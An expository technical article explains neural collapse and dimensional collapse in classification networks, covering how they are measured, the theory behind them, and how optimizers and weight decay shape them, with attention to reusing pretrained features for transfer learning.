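# Neural collapse and dimensional collapse in supervised learning, and their effect on the transfer of learned features

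## What neural collapse and dimensional collapse are

Neural collapse is a pattern that appears late in the training of neural networks that classify inputs, most often images. Just before such a network picks a class, it represents each input as a long list of numbers. As training continues, the lists for all training images of one class become nearly identical, and the classes settle at equal distances from one another. Dimensional collapse is a broader condition in which the lists vary in far fewer independent directions than their length allows. When the lists are longer than the number of classes, full neural collapse always involves dimensional collapse, but dimensional collapse can also occur without neural collapse.

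Neural collapse and dimensional collapse matter to people who reuse networks. For a new image problem, people usually take a network already trained on a large classification task and build on its internal representation, rather than train one from scratch. Researchers disagree about whether collapse makes that representation less useful for the new problem or easier to reuse.

### Features and how people reuse them

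In a classification network, all the layers except the last turn an input x into a vector h(x) of p numbers, called the features of that input. The last layer is a linear classifier. It has a weight vector w and a bias b for each class, computes the score w·h(x) + b for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. Two inputs with the same features therefore get the same scores, even if the inputs themselves are very different.

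Supervised learning trains a network on labelled examples, usually by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Contrastive learning typically uses no labels. It trains the network to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image (cropped or recoloured, for example) and dissimilar features for different images.

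The source task is the one a network first trains on, and the target task is the new one. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, describe the popular method of training a large network on a source task with many classes, such as classifying the photographs in ImageNet, and then training a much smaller model on its features with the available target data. The part of the network kept for the target task is the backbone. Some training methods also place a small extra network, the projector head, between the backbone and the loss, and practitioners usually discard this head after training.

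The two common ways to use the backbone are linear probing and fine-tuning. A linear probe freezes the backbone and trains only a new linear classifier on top. *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses linear probes in most of its experiments. Fine-tuning continues training some or all of the backbone's weights on the target task, so unlike a probe, it can change the features.

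### The four properties

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They measured three families of image network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits in 10 classes), FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR10, CIFAR100, STL10 and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). For each pairing of network and dataset, they tried 10 or 25 learning rates, training 480 models in all, and kept the model with the lowest test error. They gave every class the same number of training examples and used no data augmentation.

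The experiment trained networks for unusually long, 300 epochs (passes through the data) on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets. This was well past the point at which the networks classified practically every training image correctly. Papyan and colleagues call the training after that point the terminal phase. The training error is already zero, but the loss is not, so the weights keep changing. In practice, they counted the phase as starting at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% on ImageNet, because a few mislabelled images can keep a network from ever reaching 100%.

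They saw four things happen:

1. Variability collapse (NC1). The features of each training example converge to the mean of their class, and variation within classes becomes negligible.
2. Convergence to a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF (NC2). Once the overall mean is subtracted, the class means have equal length, and every pair of them forms the same angle, the widest that all pairs can share.
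3. Self-duality (NC3). The classifier's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean, up to a common rescaling.
4. Nearest class mean (NC4). The network's decision comes to agree with a much simpler rule, which picks the class whose mean lies closest to the features.

NC1 and NC2 describe the features, and NC3 and NC4 largely follow from them. Papyan and colleagues proved this for a classifier fitted by least squares. Write M for the matrix whose columns are the K centred class means. An older result by Webb and Lowe gives the best weights as Mᵀ times the pseudo-inverse of the features' total covariance, divided by K. Under NC1, no variation remains within classes, so that covariance is MMᵀ/K and the weights reduce to the pseudo-inverse of M. Under NC2, all the non-zero singular values of M are equal, so its pseudo-inverse is a multiple of Mᵀ. The weights are therefore the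 rescaled class means, which is NC3. Because the means have equal length, the class with the highest score is always the one with the nearest mean, which is NC4. A second theorem in the same paper proves the same for the maximum-margin classifier, which is the one cross-entropy training leads to when the features are fixed. Someone who reuses a backbone discards the old classifier, so NC1 and NC2 are the properties that matter for transfer.

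Later work found that the four properties do not always appear together. In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran more than 3,900 trainings, mostly of small networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10, and varied the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Plain stochastic gradient descent, which Papyan and colleagues had used, produced all four properties, but AdamW, a popular optimizer, did not. AdamW's best run scored 0.01 on NC1 and 0.14 on NC2 (lower is better), slightly better than gradient descent's 0.02 and 0.19, but it scored 0.49 on NC3 against gradient descent's 0.13. This is consistent with the theorems, which describe a classifier at the exact optimum of a particular problem, because a finite run with AdamW may not reach that optimum. Zhao and colleagues also found that NC4 held whenever training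 accuracy came close to 100%, regardless of the other three properties, so NC4 alone is weak evidence of neural collapse.

The original finding has two limits. First, it concerns training data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), by Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, stresses this point and reports that the collapse does not hold on test images. Second, the benefits that Papyan and colleagues attributed to the terminal phase were uneven. Test accuracy rose between reaching zero training error and the last epoch in 18 of their 21 pairings of network and dataset, with a median gain of about 0.35 percentage points. But on ImageNet, the hardest dataset and the closest to practical pretraining, accuracy fell for two of the three networks, including a drop from 65.0% to 62.4% for DenseNet.

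### Measuring collapse within classes

Suppose there are K classes of equal size. Let μ_c be the mean feature vector of class c and μ_G the mean over all training examples. Two covariance matrices carry the information:

Σ_W = average over all examples of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ

Σ_B = average over all classes of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ

The within-class covariance Σ_W describes how examples scatter around the mean of their own class. The between-class covariance Σ_B describes how the class means scatter around the overall mean. Their sum is the total covariance of the features.

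In its strict form, NC1 is the statement that Σ_W goes to zero. But a network could shrink Σ_W merely by shrinking all its features, so Papyan and colleagues plot a ratio, which also goes by the name NC1:

NC1 = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / K

Here Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and † marks the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only in the directions where it is not zero. Σ_B has no ordinary inverse because it is zero in every direction along which the class means do not differ. The ratio is in effect noise divided by signal. It falls when examples move closer to their class means or when the means move apart, and it does not change when every feature is multiplied by ten.

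Galanti and colleagues prefer a measure that works on pairs of classes, the class-distance normalized variance or CDNV:

CDNV(i, j) = (Var_i + Var_j) / (2 ‖μ_i − μ_j‖²)

Var_i is the average squared distance between the features of class i and their mean. Researchers compute the CDNV for every pair of classes and average the results. The CDNV makes proofs simpler and needs no matrix inversion, which Li, Liu and colleagues note can take a lot of computation for large models.

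For example, suppose there are two classes and a single feature, with class means +1 and −1 and a variance of 0.1 in each class. Then Σ_W = 0.1. The overall mean is 0, so Σ_B = (1² + (−1)²)/2 = 1 and NC1 = (0.1/1)/2 = 0.05. The class means are 2 apart, so CDNV = (0.1 + 0.1)/(2 × 4) = 0.025.

Lower values mean more collapse, so a network with "high NC1" has classes that are still spread out. The example also shows that two reasonable measures can differ by a factor of two on the same features. Papers also define NC1 differently. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) defines it as Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B), which would give 0.1 here. *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?* (2024) also uses the traces of the two matrices, in a version that Tirer and colleagues introduced in 2023 and several later papers adopted.

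With more than one feature, these choices no longer differ only by constant factors. We can add a second feature to the example, with mean 0 and variance 1 within each class. It might record the lighting in a photograph, which is unrelated to the label.

| Measure | One feature | With the second feature |
|---|---|---|
| NC1 with pseudo-inverse | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| NC1 as ratio of traces | 0.1 | 1.1 |
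| CDNV | 0.025 | 0.275 |

The pseudo-inverse discards every direction in which the class means coincide, so the new feature does not affect the first measure, while the other two increase elevenfold. A network can therefore appear fully collapsed by the original formula even when images of the same class still differ greatly in directions unrelated to the source labels. A target task may well need those directions, so it is worth checking which formula a claim of collapse is based on.

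There is also no official value at which collapse begins, so "collapsed" is best read as a relative term throughout this literature. Zhao and colleagues observe that practical training never drives the measures to exactly zero, and that each measure has its own scale. Their lowest values were around 0.1 for NC2 and NC3, and about ten times lower for NC1. They therefore compared each network with its own values before training and with the lowest values any run achieved.

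### Counting the directions that features use

Dimensional collapse needs a different measure, which counts the directions in which the features vary and ignores labels. If the feature vectors are the rows of a matrix Z, its singular values σ_1, σ_2, … give the extent of the data along perpendicular directions, and the number of non-zero singular values is the rank. The rank is of little use here because rounding error alone can change it drastically, as *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) points out. It also gives a direction with almost no variation the same weight as the strongest one.

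In 2007 Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a smooth replacement. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all, treat the results as probabilities, and take the exponential of their entropy:

p_k = σ_k / (σ_1 + σ_2 + …)

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k), summed over all k

The effective rank equals 1 when all the data lie along one direction. It never exceeds the ordinary rank, and the two are equal only when all the non-zero singular values are the same. A matrix with singular values 9 and 1 has rank 2 but an effective rank of about 1.38, which reflects how little the second direction contributes. Garrido and colleagues applied the formula to learned features, adding a tiny constant for numerical stability, and found that 25,600 images were enough for an accurate value. They advise using it only to compare runs of the same training method, since rank is one of several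 influences on quality.

The effective rank also depends on which values go into the formula. Some authors use the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix instead of the singular values. For centred data, those eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of the singular values, so 9 and 1 become 81 and 1, and the effective rank drops from 1.38 to 1.07. The gap can be much larger in real networks. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) computed both versions on a middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 1,024 numbers per feature vector. The model was an ordinary pretrained checkpoint with nothing wrong with it. The singular values gave an effective rank of 120 and the eigenvalues gave 1.06, because a single direction carried 99.5% of the variance and squaring made it outweigh all the others.

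The effective rank can also depend on whether the mean is subtracted first. Wang damaged the same model in three runs by training it at too high a learning rate. The effective rank fell in all three when computed without centring, but rose in two of them when computed with it. A reported drop in effective rank is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the rank was computed.

### Why neural collapse leaves at most K − 1 dimensions

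If NC1 holds exactly, the features of every training example equal the mean for its class. The features of the whole training set, perhaps a million images, then consist of only K distinct points, one per class. If the classes are of equal size, the K class means add up to zero once the overall mean is subtracted from each. Any one of these centred means is then minus the sum of the others, so together they span at most K − 1 dimensions.

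The number of source classes determines how many directions of variation remain in the features, regardless of the network's width or the richness of the images. Two classes leave one direction, and ten leave 9. With 1,000 classes and feature vectors of length 2,048, which the common ResNet-50 network produces, 999 directions remain and the other 1,049 carry no variation. This is dimensional collapse, and it follows from the first of the four properties alone.

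Under NC2, the network also uses all K − 1 directions equally. Papyan and colleagues note that the matrix of centred means of a simplex ETF has exactly K − 1 non-zero singular values, all equal. By Roy and Vetterli's condition, the effective rank of the centred features is then exactly K − 1, whether computed from singular values or eigenvalues, because the squares of equal singular values are also equal. Conversely, *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) takes an effective rank of K − 1 among the class means as the sign that they have formed a simplex ETF.

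The angle between the means follows from the same fact that they sum to zero. Let each have length a, and let every pair have the same cosine q. The squared length of the sum contains K terms of a² and K(K − 1) terms of a²q, so

0 = K a² + K(K − 1) a² q, which gives q = −1/(K − 1).

The squared length of a sum of vectors cannot be negative, so K equally long vectors cannot have an average pairwise cosine below −1/(K − 1). In this sense, the classes are as far apart as possible. Two class means point in opposite directions, three means form 120° angles in a plane, and four means point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. For ten classes the cosine is −1/9, an angle of about 96°, and for 1,000 classes the means are almost at right angles.

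Because this symmetry separates every pair of class means equally, the means no longer show which classes resemble each other. In a perfectly collapsed ImageNet network, the mean for huskies would be as far from the mean for another dog breed as from the mean for teapots.

Real networks don't fully reach this limit. Some variation remains within each class, and part of it may lie outside the K − 1 directions, so the measured effective rank of real features can exceed K − 1. Much of the dispute about transfer depends on whether a linear probe can use this remaining variation, which is an empirical question.

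### Other things called collapse

Neural collapse is a geometric arrangement inside a single classifier trained on ordinary labelled data. It is unrelated to model collapse, the sense of "collapse" most often used in the news, in which generative models degrade over successive generations because each trains on text or images that earlier models produced. Rare patterns drop out and the output grows uniform. Xie and Hu (2026) distinguish the two terms in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*.

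In complete collapse, a network maps every image to the same point in feature space. A network trained without labels, and only to give two altered copies of an image similar features, can meet that objective trivially by collapsing in this way. Supervised training does not reward complete collapse, because a classifier cannot tell classes apart when all inputs have the same features.

Dimensional collapse was first named in this label-free setting. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without labels and gave its projector head two outputs so they could plot them. With no safeguard, all images landed on one point, and a linear probe on the representation reached only 28.6% accuracy. Forcing each output to have a fixed variance ruled out the single point and raised accuracy to 69.5%, but the images now lay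 along a line, because either output determined the other. Removing the correlation between the outputs spread the images over the plane and raised accuracy to 72.5%. With 128 outputs, the same three steps gave 35.4%, 70.9% and 84.4%, so dimensional collapse reduced accuracy much more when there were more dimensions to lose. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, later found it in contrastive training too, even though that method explicitly pushes different images apart.

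This form of collapse does not involve classes. As in the supervised form, a few directions carry all the variance, but their number is not tied to the number of classes, K, and images of the same kind need not map to the same point. Evidence from one setting therefore does not carry over to the other without further argument.

Dimensional collapse is also a matter of degree. In *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, Li, Efros and Pathak (2022) trained networks on different fractions of ImageNet with SimSiam, a label-free method that does not push the features of different images apart. A ResNet-18 trained on 1% of the images showed no collapse. At 5% and above, about 80 of its 512 singular values fell to zero. Yet the slightly collapsed 5% network classified images by their nearest neighbours more accurately than the 1% network did. Li, Efros and Pathak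 suspect that its much lower training loss made up for the lost directions. At larger fractions, further collapse did go with lower accuracy, so collapse can do harm, but a count of dimensions is not enough to predict accuracy.

Class collapse, finally, is nearly the same as neural collapse. The term comes from work on supervised contrastive learning, which trains a network to pull together the representations of images from the same class and push apart those from different classes. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, use it for the case in which all points of a class map to the same representation, which is the limit of NC1. The separate name reflects a concern about losing the differences between subclasses. The usual test is coarse-to-fine transfer, which means training on broad classes such as "dog" and "cat", then checking whether the features still distinguish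 beagles from poodles. If the collapse were exact, every dog in the training set would have the same features, and no classifier built on them, linear or otherwise, could separate the breeds.

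## Why classification training concentrates variance in a few directions

Two ordinary parts of training make features collapse to class means at equal angles, although the cross-entropy loss refers to neither class means nor equal angles. The gradient of the loss pushes features in only a few directions, and weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, shrinks any variation that the loss does not sustain.

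### How the loss moves a feature vector

Write W for the matrix whose rows are the class weight vectors w_1, …, w_K. For an input with features h, the classifier computes the scores Wh + b. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities p_1, …, p_K by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum. Let y be the vector with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, and its gradient with respect to the features is

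Wᵀ(p − y) = Σ (p_c − y_c) w_c, summed over all classes c

Gradient descent moves h the opposite way. Suppose there are three classes, the first is correct, and the current probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Then p − y = (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and the step is proportional to

0.3 w_1 − 0.2 w_2 − 0.1 w_3 = 0.2 (w_1 − w_2) + 0.1 (w_1 − w_3)

The coefficients always sum to zero, because p and y each sum to one. Every step is therefore a combination of differences between weight vectors, and K vectors have at most K − 1 independent differences. With ten classes and 512 features, the gradient of the loss can move each feature vector in at most 9 independent directions and is zero along the other 503.

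The loss does not remove variation from those 503 directions either, because two images can differ along them and still get identical scores. As Kothapalli's review *Neural Collapse* (2022) explains, many feature vectors produce the same scores, and a limit on vector length selects one of them. The shortest one has no component in the unused directions.

If the penalty acts directly on the features, each training step multiplies the unused component by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. With typical values of η = 0.05 and λ = 0.0005, the component takes about 40,000 steps to shrink to a third of its size. That is roughly 100 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 images, which helps explain why collapse continues long after the training error reaches zero.

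In real training, weight decay acts on the weights that produce the features, and any change to those weights moves the features of many images at once. So researchers had to simplify the network before they could prove anything about the end point of training.

### The unconstrained features model

*Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (Mixon, Parshall and Pi, 2020) proposed the simplified model that most of the theory uses. The model ignores every layer below the features and treats each training example's feature vector as a free variable. The justification is that large networks can fit almost any assignment of outputs to training inputs.

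Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, studied a version close to ordinary training. With N training examples, n in each class, they minimize

(1/N) Σ loss(W h_i + b, y_i) + (λ_W/2) ‖W‖² + (λ_H/2) Σ ‖h_i‖²

over W, b and all the feature vectors h_i together, with an optional penalty on b as well. The last term stands in for weight decay on the missing layers.

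Dimensional collapse follows because the gradient with respect to each h_i is zero at any minimum, so λ_H h_i must cancel the gradient of the loss. Every feature vector is therefore a linear combination of the weight differences from the previous section. These differences span at most K − 1 dimensions, so the feature vectors do too.

Variability collapse (NC1) takes one more step. For a fixed classifier, cross-entropy is a convex function of the features, so the loss at an average of several points is never higher than the average of their losses. Take the n feature vectors of one class and replace each with their mean m. By convexity, the loss does not rise. The penalty falls, because

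Σ ‖h_i‖² = n ‖m‖² + Σ ‖h_i − m‖²

and the replacement removes the final sum. If the features of a class differ at all, replacing them with their mean therefore strictly lowers the objective. At the optimum, every example of a class has exactly the same features.

### Why the class means end up equally far apart

We still have to choose K class means, the columns of a matrix M, and a classifier W. Zhu and colleagues prove that the simplex ETF is the best choice by finding a lower bound on the objective and determining when a solution attains it. A shorter argument from symmetry gives the intuition.

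Collect the scores of the K class means in a K × K table Z = WM. Many pairs of W and M produce the same table, and the cheapest pair incurs a penalty of

c × (sum of the singular values of Z), with c = √(n λ_W λ_H)

The objective is now a function of Z alone, and it is convex. It also doesn't depend on which class carries which name. Take any optimal table and average it over all possible renamings of the classes. By convexity, the averaged table is optimal too, and it has one value everywhere on the diagonal and another everywhere off it. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, and the constant that makes the singular values smallest gives columns that sum to zero. The result is

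Z = α (I − (1/K) 11ᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix, 11ᵀ is the matrix of all ones, and α is the gap between the correct score and each wrong one. The cheapest way to produce this table makes W a multiple of Mᵀ, which is self-duality (NC3). The inner products between the class means, MᵀM, are then proportional to Z, so the means have equal lengths and pairwise cosines of −1/(K − 1). That is a simplex ETF.

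The strength of the penalty sets the scale of this arrangement but not its shape. At the best value of α, the model assigns the correct class a probability of 1 − (K − 1)c on every training example. If c reaches 1/K, the best α is zero and all the features shrink to a single point, so too much weight decay destroys the class structure in this model.

The symmetry argument shows only that a simplex ETF is one of the optima. Zhu and colleagues prove that there are no others, apart from rotations, if the classes are of equal size and the feature vectors have at least K entries. They also prove that when the feature vectors have more than K entries, every other point where the gradient vanishes is a saddle with a downhill direction, so gradient descent can find an optimum without getting stuck in a poor local minimum. *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (2022) establishes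 the same results for the squared-error loss.

Without weight decay, cross-entropy has no minimum, because longer features and weights can always lower it further, so only their directions can settle. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) proves that gradient descent with infinitely small steps still arrives at neural collapse. The proof covers classes of equal size and a special family of starting points, which exists when the number of classes is a power of two. For eight or more classes, the paper constructs starting points from which the distance to collapse grows before it shrinks, and some trajectories stay near other arrangements for arbitrarily long. Weight decay is therefore not strictly necessary for collapse in the model, but a training run of normal length may not reach collapse without it.

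### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is the input data. The objective contains labels and feature vectors but no images, so the predicted arrangement is the same whether the classes are dog breeds or arbitrary groups.

To test whether this is realistic, Zhu and colleagues gave every CIFAR10 image a random label and trained ResNet18 networks and four-layer fully connected networks of various widths. Networks that were wide enough reached zero training error and collapsed, even though the images in each class had nothing in common. They also compared ordinary weight decay with a penalty placed directly on the features, as in the model. Both collapsed to a similar degree and reached similar test accuracy on CIFAR10 (78.42% and 77.92%).

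The random-label result supports the model as an account of training features, but it also limits what we can infer from collapse about the quality of those features. A network that has memorized random labels ends up with the same geometry as one that recognizes objects. Zhu and colleagues saw a milder form of this with correct labels, where networks trained with three different optimizers all collapsed but differed notably in test accuracy. They point out that infinitely many networks can give the training images identical collapsed features and still treat unseen images differently.

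The model's most important limitation for transfer is that it assigns no features to images outside the training set. Nothing in it would make a husky's features resemble a wolf's. It explains why variation among the training features disappears, but it cannot predict how a collapsed network will represent a new class.

More recent proofs account for the input data. Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, gave the first proof for a complete network trained from its inputs. It covers networks that have a wide first layer and end in at least two linear layers. Gradient descent with weight decay reduces the training error and balances the weights of neighbouring linear layers, which together make the features of each class converge. The class means spread evenly only under a further condition, which the paper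 proves for solutions that are nearly optimal or that stay stable at large learning rates.

*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proved that the best solutions for these architectures, which people use in practice, are approximately collapsed and get closer to full collapse as depth grows. A particular training run may not reach one of these solutions.

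### Collapse in earlier layers

People who reuse a network can take features from layers before the last, so it matters how far the collapse extends into those layers. *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (2024) credits Rangamani and colleagues (2023) with the first systematic measurements of intermediate layers, where they also found variability collapse.

A year earlier, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran had reported a preliminary result of this kind in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. They trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers on 1,000 MNIST digits for 80,000 steps and tracked the within-class variance at each layer. The last hidden layer collapsed first and most completely, the second collapsed later and less, and the first collapsed least. They called this pattern cascading collapse and suggested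 that once the last layer has settled, it acts as a fixed target for the layer below, which then settles too. This was a single small experiment, and they could not tell whether the earlier layers would eventually collapse fully or level off.

Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) provide firmer evidence in *Topological Neural Collapse*. They trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, using ten random seeds per dataset. After the start of training, NC1 was lower in deeper layers, and it kept falling at every layer as training continued. At the last hidden layer, it fell from 21.3 to 0.034 on CIFAR10 and from 48.1 to 0.0013 on CIFAR100.

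In *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026) instead found a split between early and late layers. They compared each layer's ratio of within-class to between-class variance with its value after the first epoch, in fully connected, VGG and ResNet networks. The ratio tended to rise in the early layers and fall in the later ones, and the boundary between the two groups stabilized early in training. They could then replace the later layers with a simple classifier partway through training and keep about the same accuracy. This fits the idea that the later layers mostly compress, which is related to the tunnel effect.

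The two studies disagree about whether the early layers become more or less collapsed during training, but they used different formulas. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto used the pseudo-inverse version, which ignores variation in directions where the class means coincide, while the ratio of total variances includes it. Early layers might well lose variation in the directions that separate classes while gaining it in others. On either measure, collapse is strongest near the output, so features from an earlier layer keep more of the differences between images of one class.

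### Solutions with fewer than K − 1 directions

The even spread of the class means is also less certain when the theory includes several layers. In *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*, Tirer and Bruna (2022) added a second layer to the model, and full collapse remained optimal. With more layers, full collapse is no longer optimal.

The reason lies in how weight decay adds up over a product of matrices. Suppose m matrices multiply to a given matrix with singular values s_1, s_2, and so on. The smallest possible total of their squared sizes is

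m (s_1^(2/m) + s_2^(2/m) + …)

The original model has two factors, W and the features, so m = 2 and the penalty is proportional to the sum of the singular values. One singular value of 4 then has the same penalty as four singular values of 1. With eight factors, the penalty is about 11 for the single large value and 32 for the four small ones. As m grows, the penalty becomes nearly the same for every non-zero singular value, so the total approaches a count of the directions in use. Researchers call this bias toward fewer directions low-rank bias. A simplex ETF spreads its variance equally over K − 1 directions, so its penalty is high in a deep network.

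Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, found an explicit arrangement that, with squared-error loss, beats full collapse whenever there are at least ten classes and three layers, or at least six classes and four layers. It gives each class a pair of coordinates instead of its own direction. Five coordinates form ten pairs, enough for ten classes, and in general the number of directions grows only with the square root of K. A final ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, raises the rank again so that a linear classifier can separate all the classes.

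Only the arrangement of the class means changes. Súkeník and colleagues proved that variability collapse in the last layer remains optimal at any depth, and all their experiments ended with it. This makes sense because removing variation within classes reduces both the length of the features and the number of directions they vary in.

Gradient descent finds such solutions, at least under heavy weight decay. Súkeník and colleagues trained a ResNet20 with five extra fully connected layers. On CIFAR10, with a weight decay of 0.08, the class means in the third of these layers had rank 8 or 9, where full collapse in their model would give 10. On MNIST, with a weight decay of 0.04, the rank was between 5 and 7. These weight decay values are extreme (0.0005 is more typical), and in their simplified model, ordinary collapse returned with small weight decay and wide layers.

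Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, extended the result to cross-entropy, using linear layers on top of free features. They also showed that two dimensions are enough to classify any number of classes correctly, because if the class means are different points on a circle, each mean has a larger inner product with itself than with any other. In very deep models with weak regularization, nearly all the variance of the best solution's scores lies in at most two directions.

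Garrod and Keating give two reasons why real networks so often show the full K − 1 directions, even though other arrangements have lower loss. First, when weight decay is weak, no small step away from ordinary collapse clearly lowers the loss, so gradient descent can settle there. Second, wide networks can realize ordinary collapse in many more ways than the lower-loss arrangements, which makes it easier to reach. They offer the second reason as a heuristic, without a proof.

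The 2025 proof that collapse is nearly optimal in deep ResNets and transformers seems to conflict with this, but the architectures differ. Each block of a residual network adds its output to its input, so features can pass unchanged through a block whose weights are all zero. The network can then carry many directions through many layers without needing larger weights, so the pressure towards low rank is probably much weaker.

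For transfer, the low-rank results mean that at most K − 1 directions, and possibly fewer, separate the source classes. They also show that NC1 has firmer theoretical support than NC2.

### Optimizers and weight decay

Zhao and colleagues show that neural collapse can depend on the training algorithm. In 2021, Zhu and colleagues had concluded that it does not. Their theorem guaranteed that any method able to escape saddle points would reach neural collapse, and ResNet18 networks trained with gradient descent, Adam and L-BFGS all collapsed. Their experiments did not include AdamW, which applies weight decay differently from Adam.

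Coupled weight decay, used in Adam, adds λW to the gradient before the optimizer processes it. Decoupled weight decay, used in AdamW, shrinks the weights in a separate step. The two are identical for gradient descent without momentum. But Adam and AdamW divide each coordinate of the gradient by an estimate of its usual size, and this rescales coupled decay but not decoupled decay.

Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet9 and a VGG9 for 200 epochs with every combination of six optimizers, three learning rates, six momentum values and six strengths of weight decay. The optimizers were Adam, AdamW, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), SGD with decoupled weight decay (SGDW), and two versions of Signum, which uses only the sign of each coordinate. The table gives their results for the ResNet9 on FashionMNIST, where lower values mean stronger collapse.

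| Optimizer | Weight decay | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | coupled | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| SGDW | decoupled | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Adam | coupled | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | decoupled | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Signum | coupled | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SignumW | decoupled | 0.30 | 1.15 | 1.40 |

The gradient for the classifier is (p − y)hᵀ, and the entries of p − y sum to zero, so a step of gradient descent leaves the sum of the K class weight vectors unchanged. Weight decay then shrinks that sum exponentially towards zero, as a simplex ETF requires. With an optimizer that keeps only the signs of the gradient, the steps no longer cancel. If one class gets a step of +1 and the other K − 1 classes get −1, the steps add up to −(K − 2). Zhao and colleagues proved that, with decoupled weight decay, the sum then grows to a fixed nonzero size that depends on K and λ. With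 coupled decay, the penalty can eventually flip the signs, and the sum can return to zero if the learning rate decreases suitably.

The proof covers only a simplified case, with sign-based steps and features already fixed at collapse, but an experiment on a real network also supports the explanation. Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet9 on MNIST with a mixture of coupled and decoupled weight decay, keeping the total at 0.0005. As the coupled share rose, NC2 and NC3 improved smoothly, while validation accuracy barely changed. Their preliminary runs with vision transformers gave largely similar results.

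Decoupled SGD has high values in the table because it progressed slowly, not because it cannot reach collapse. With better settings, it reached 0.01, 0.15 and 0.10, and its NC3 was lower than any other optimizer's. AdamW's best run lacked only the alignment between classifier and features, which does not matter for transfer, so a backbone trained with AdamW can be just as collapsed as any other. Even in the table, AdamW's NC1 is 97% lower than before training.

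The amount of weight decay mattered for every optimizer. Zhao and colleagues saw no clear collapse without weight decay, and increasing it strengthened the collapse up to the point where the network stopped learning. Momentum strengthened the effect. Two runs with nearly the same final training loss could differ considerably in their collapse measures, so a low training loss is not enough to tell how collapsed a network is.

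*Neural Collapse Dynamics* also reports that weight decay of 0.0005 or more prevented collapse in fully connected networks trained with Adam. Zhu and colleagues obtained collapse with Adam at 0.0005 in a ResNet18, so the upper limit on weight decay depends on the network.

The loss function affects how quickly features collapse. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, a network trained with cross-entropy alone classified every training image correctly from epoch 10, yet its NC1 was still above 0.076 after 600 epochs. Switching to squared error after 200 epochs brought NC1 below 0.01 in comparable networks. Garrod and colleagues' analysis suggests that cross-entropy is slower because its gradient shrinks exponentially as the scores grow, so progress toward collapse nearly stops.

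Two ordinary features of large-scale pretraining also weaken collapse. Data augmentation, which randomly alters training images, increases the variation within classes. More training data has a similar effect over a finite run. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran trained ResNet18 networks on between 12,500 and 50,000 CIFAR10 images, stopping each at the same very low loss, and the networks trained on more data kept more within-class variance. Practical backbones may therefore collapse less than the networks in small experiments designed to produce collapse.

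### Unequal classes, many classes and regression

The proof of variability collapse treats each class separately, so it holds for classes of any size. The proof of the even spread assumes that renaming the classes leaves the objective unchanged, which is not true if one class has 5,000 images and another has 50. Garrod and colleagues cite work by Thrampoulidis and others on imbalanced classes, where the optimal arrangement departs from the simplex ETF by an amount that depends on the degree of imbalance and the number of classes.

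The class means cannot form a simplex ETF when the classes far outnumber the features, because a simplex ETF with K means needs K − 1 dimensions. Zhu and colleagues give recommendation and document retrieval as cases where this happens. Language models are another, since they choose among a large vocabulary of tokens. Examples of one class should still share the same features, by the convexity argument. But the class means can spread over every available dimension, so variability collapse no longer forces dimensional collapse.

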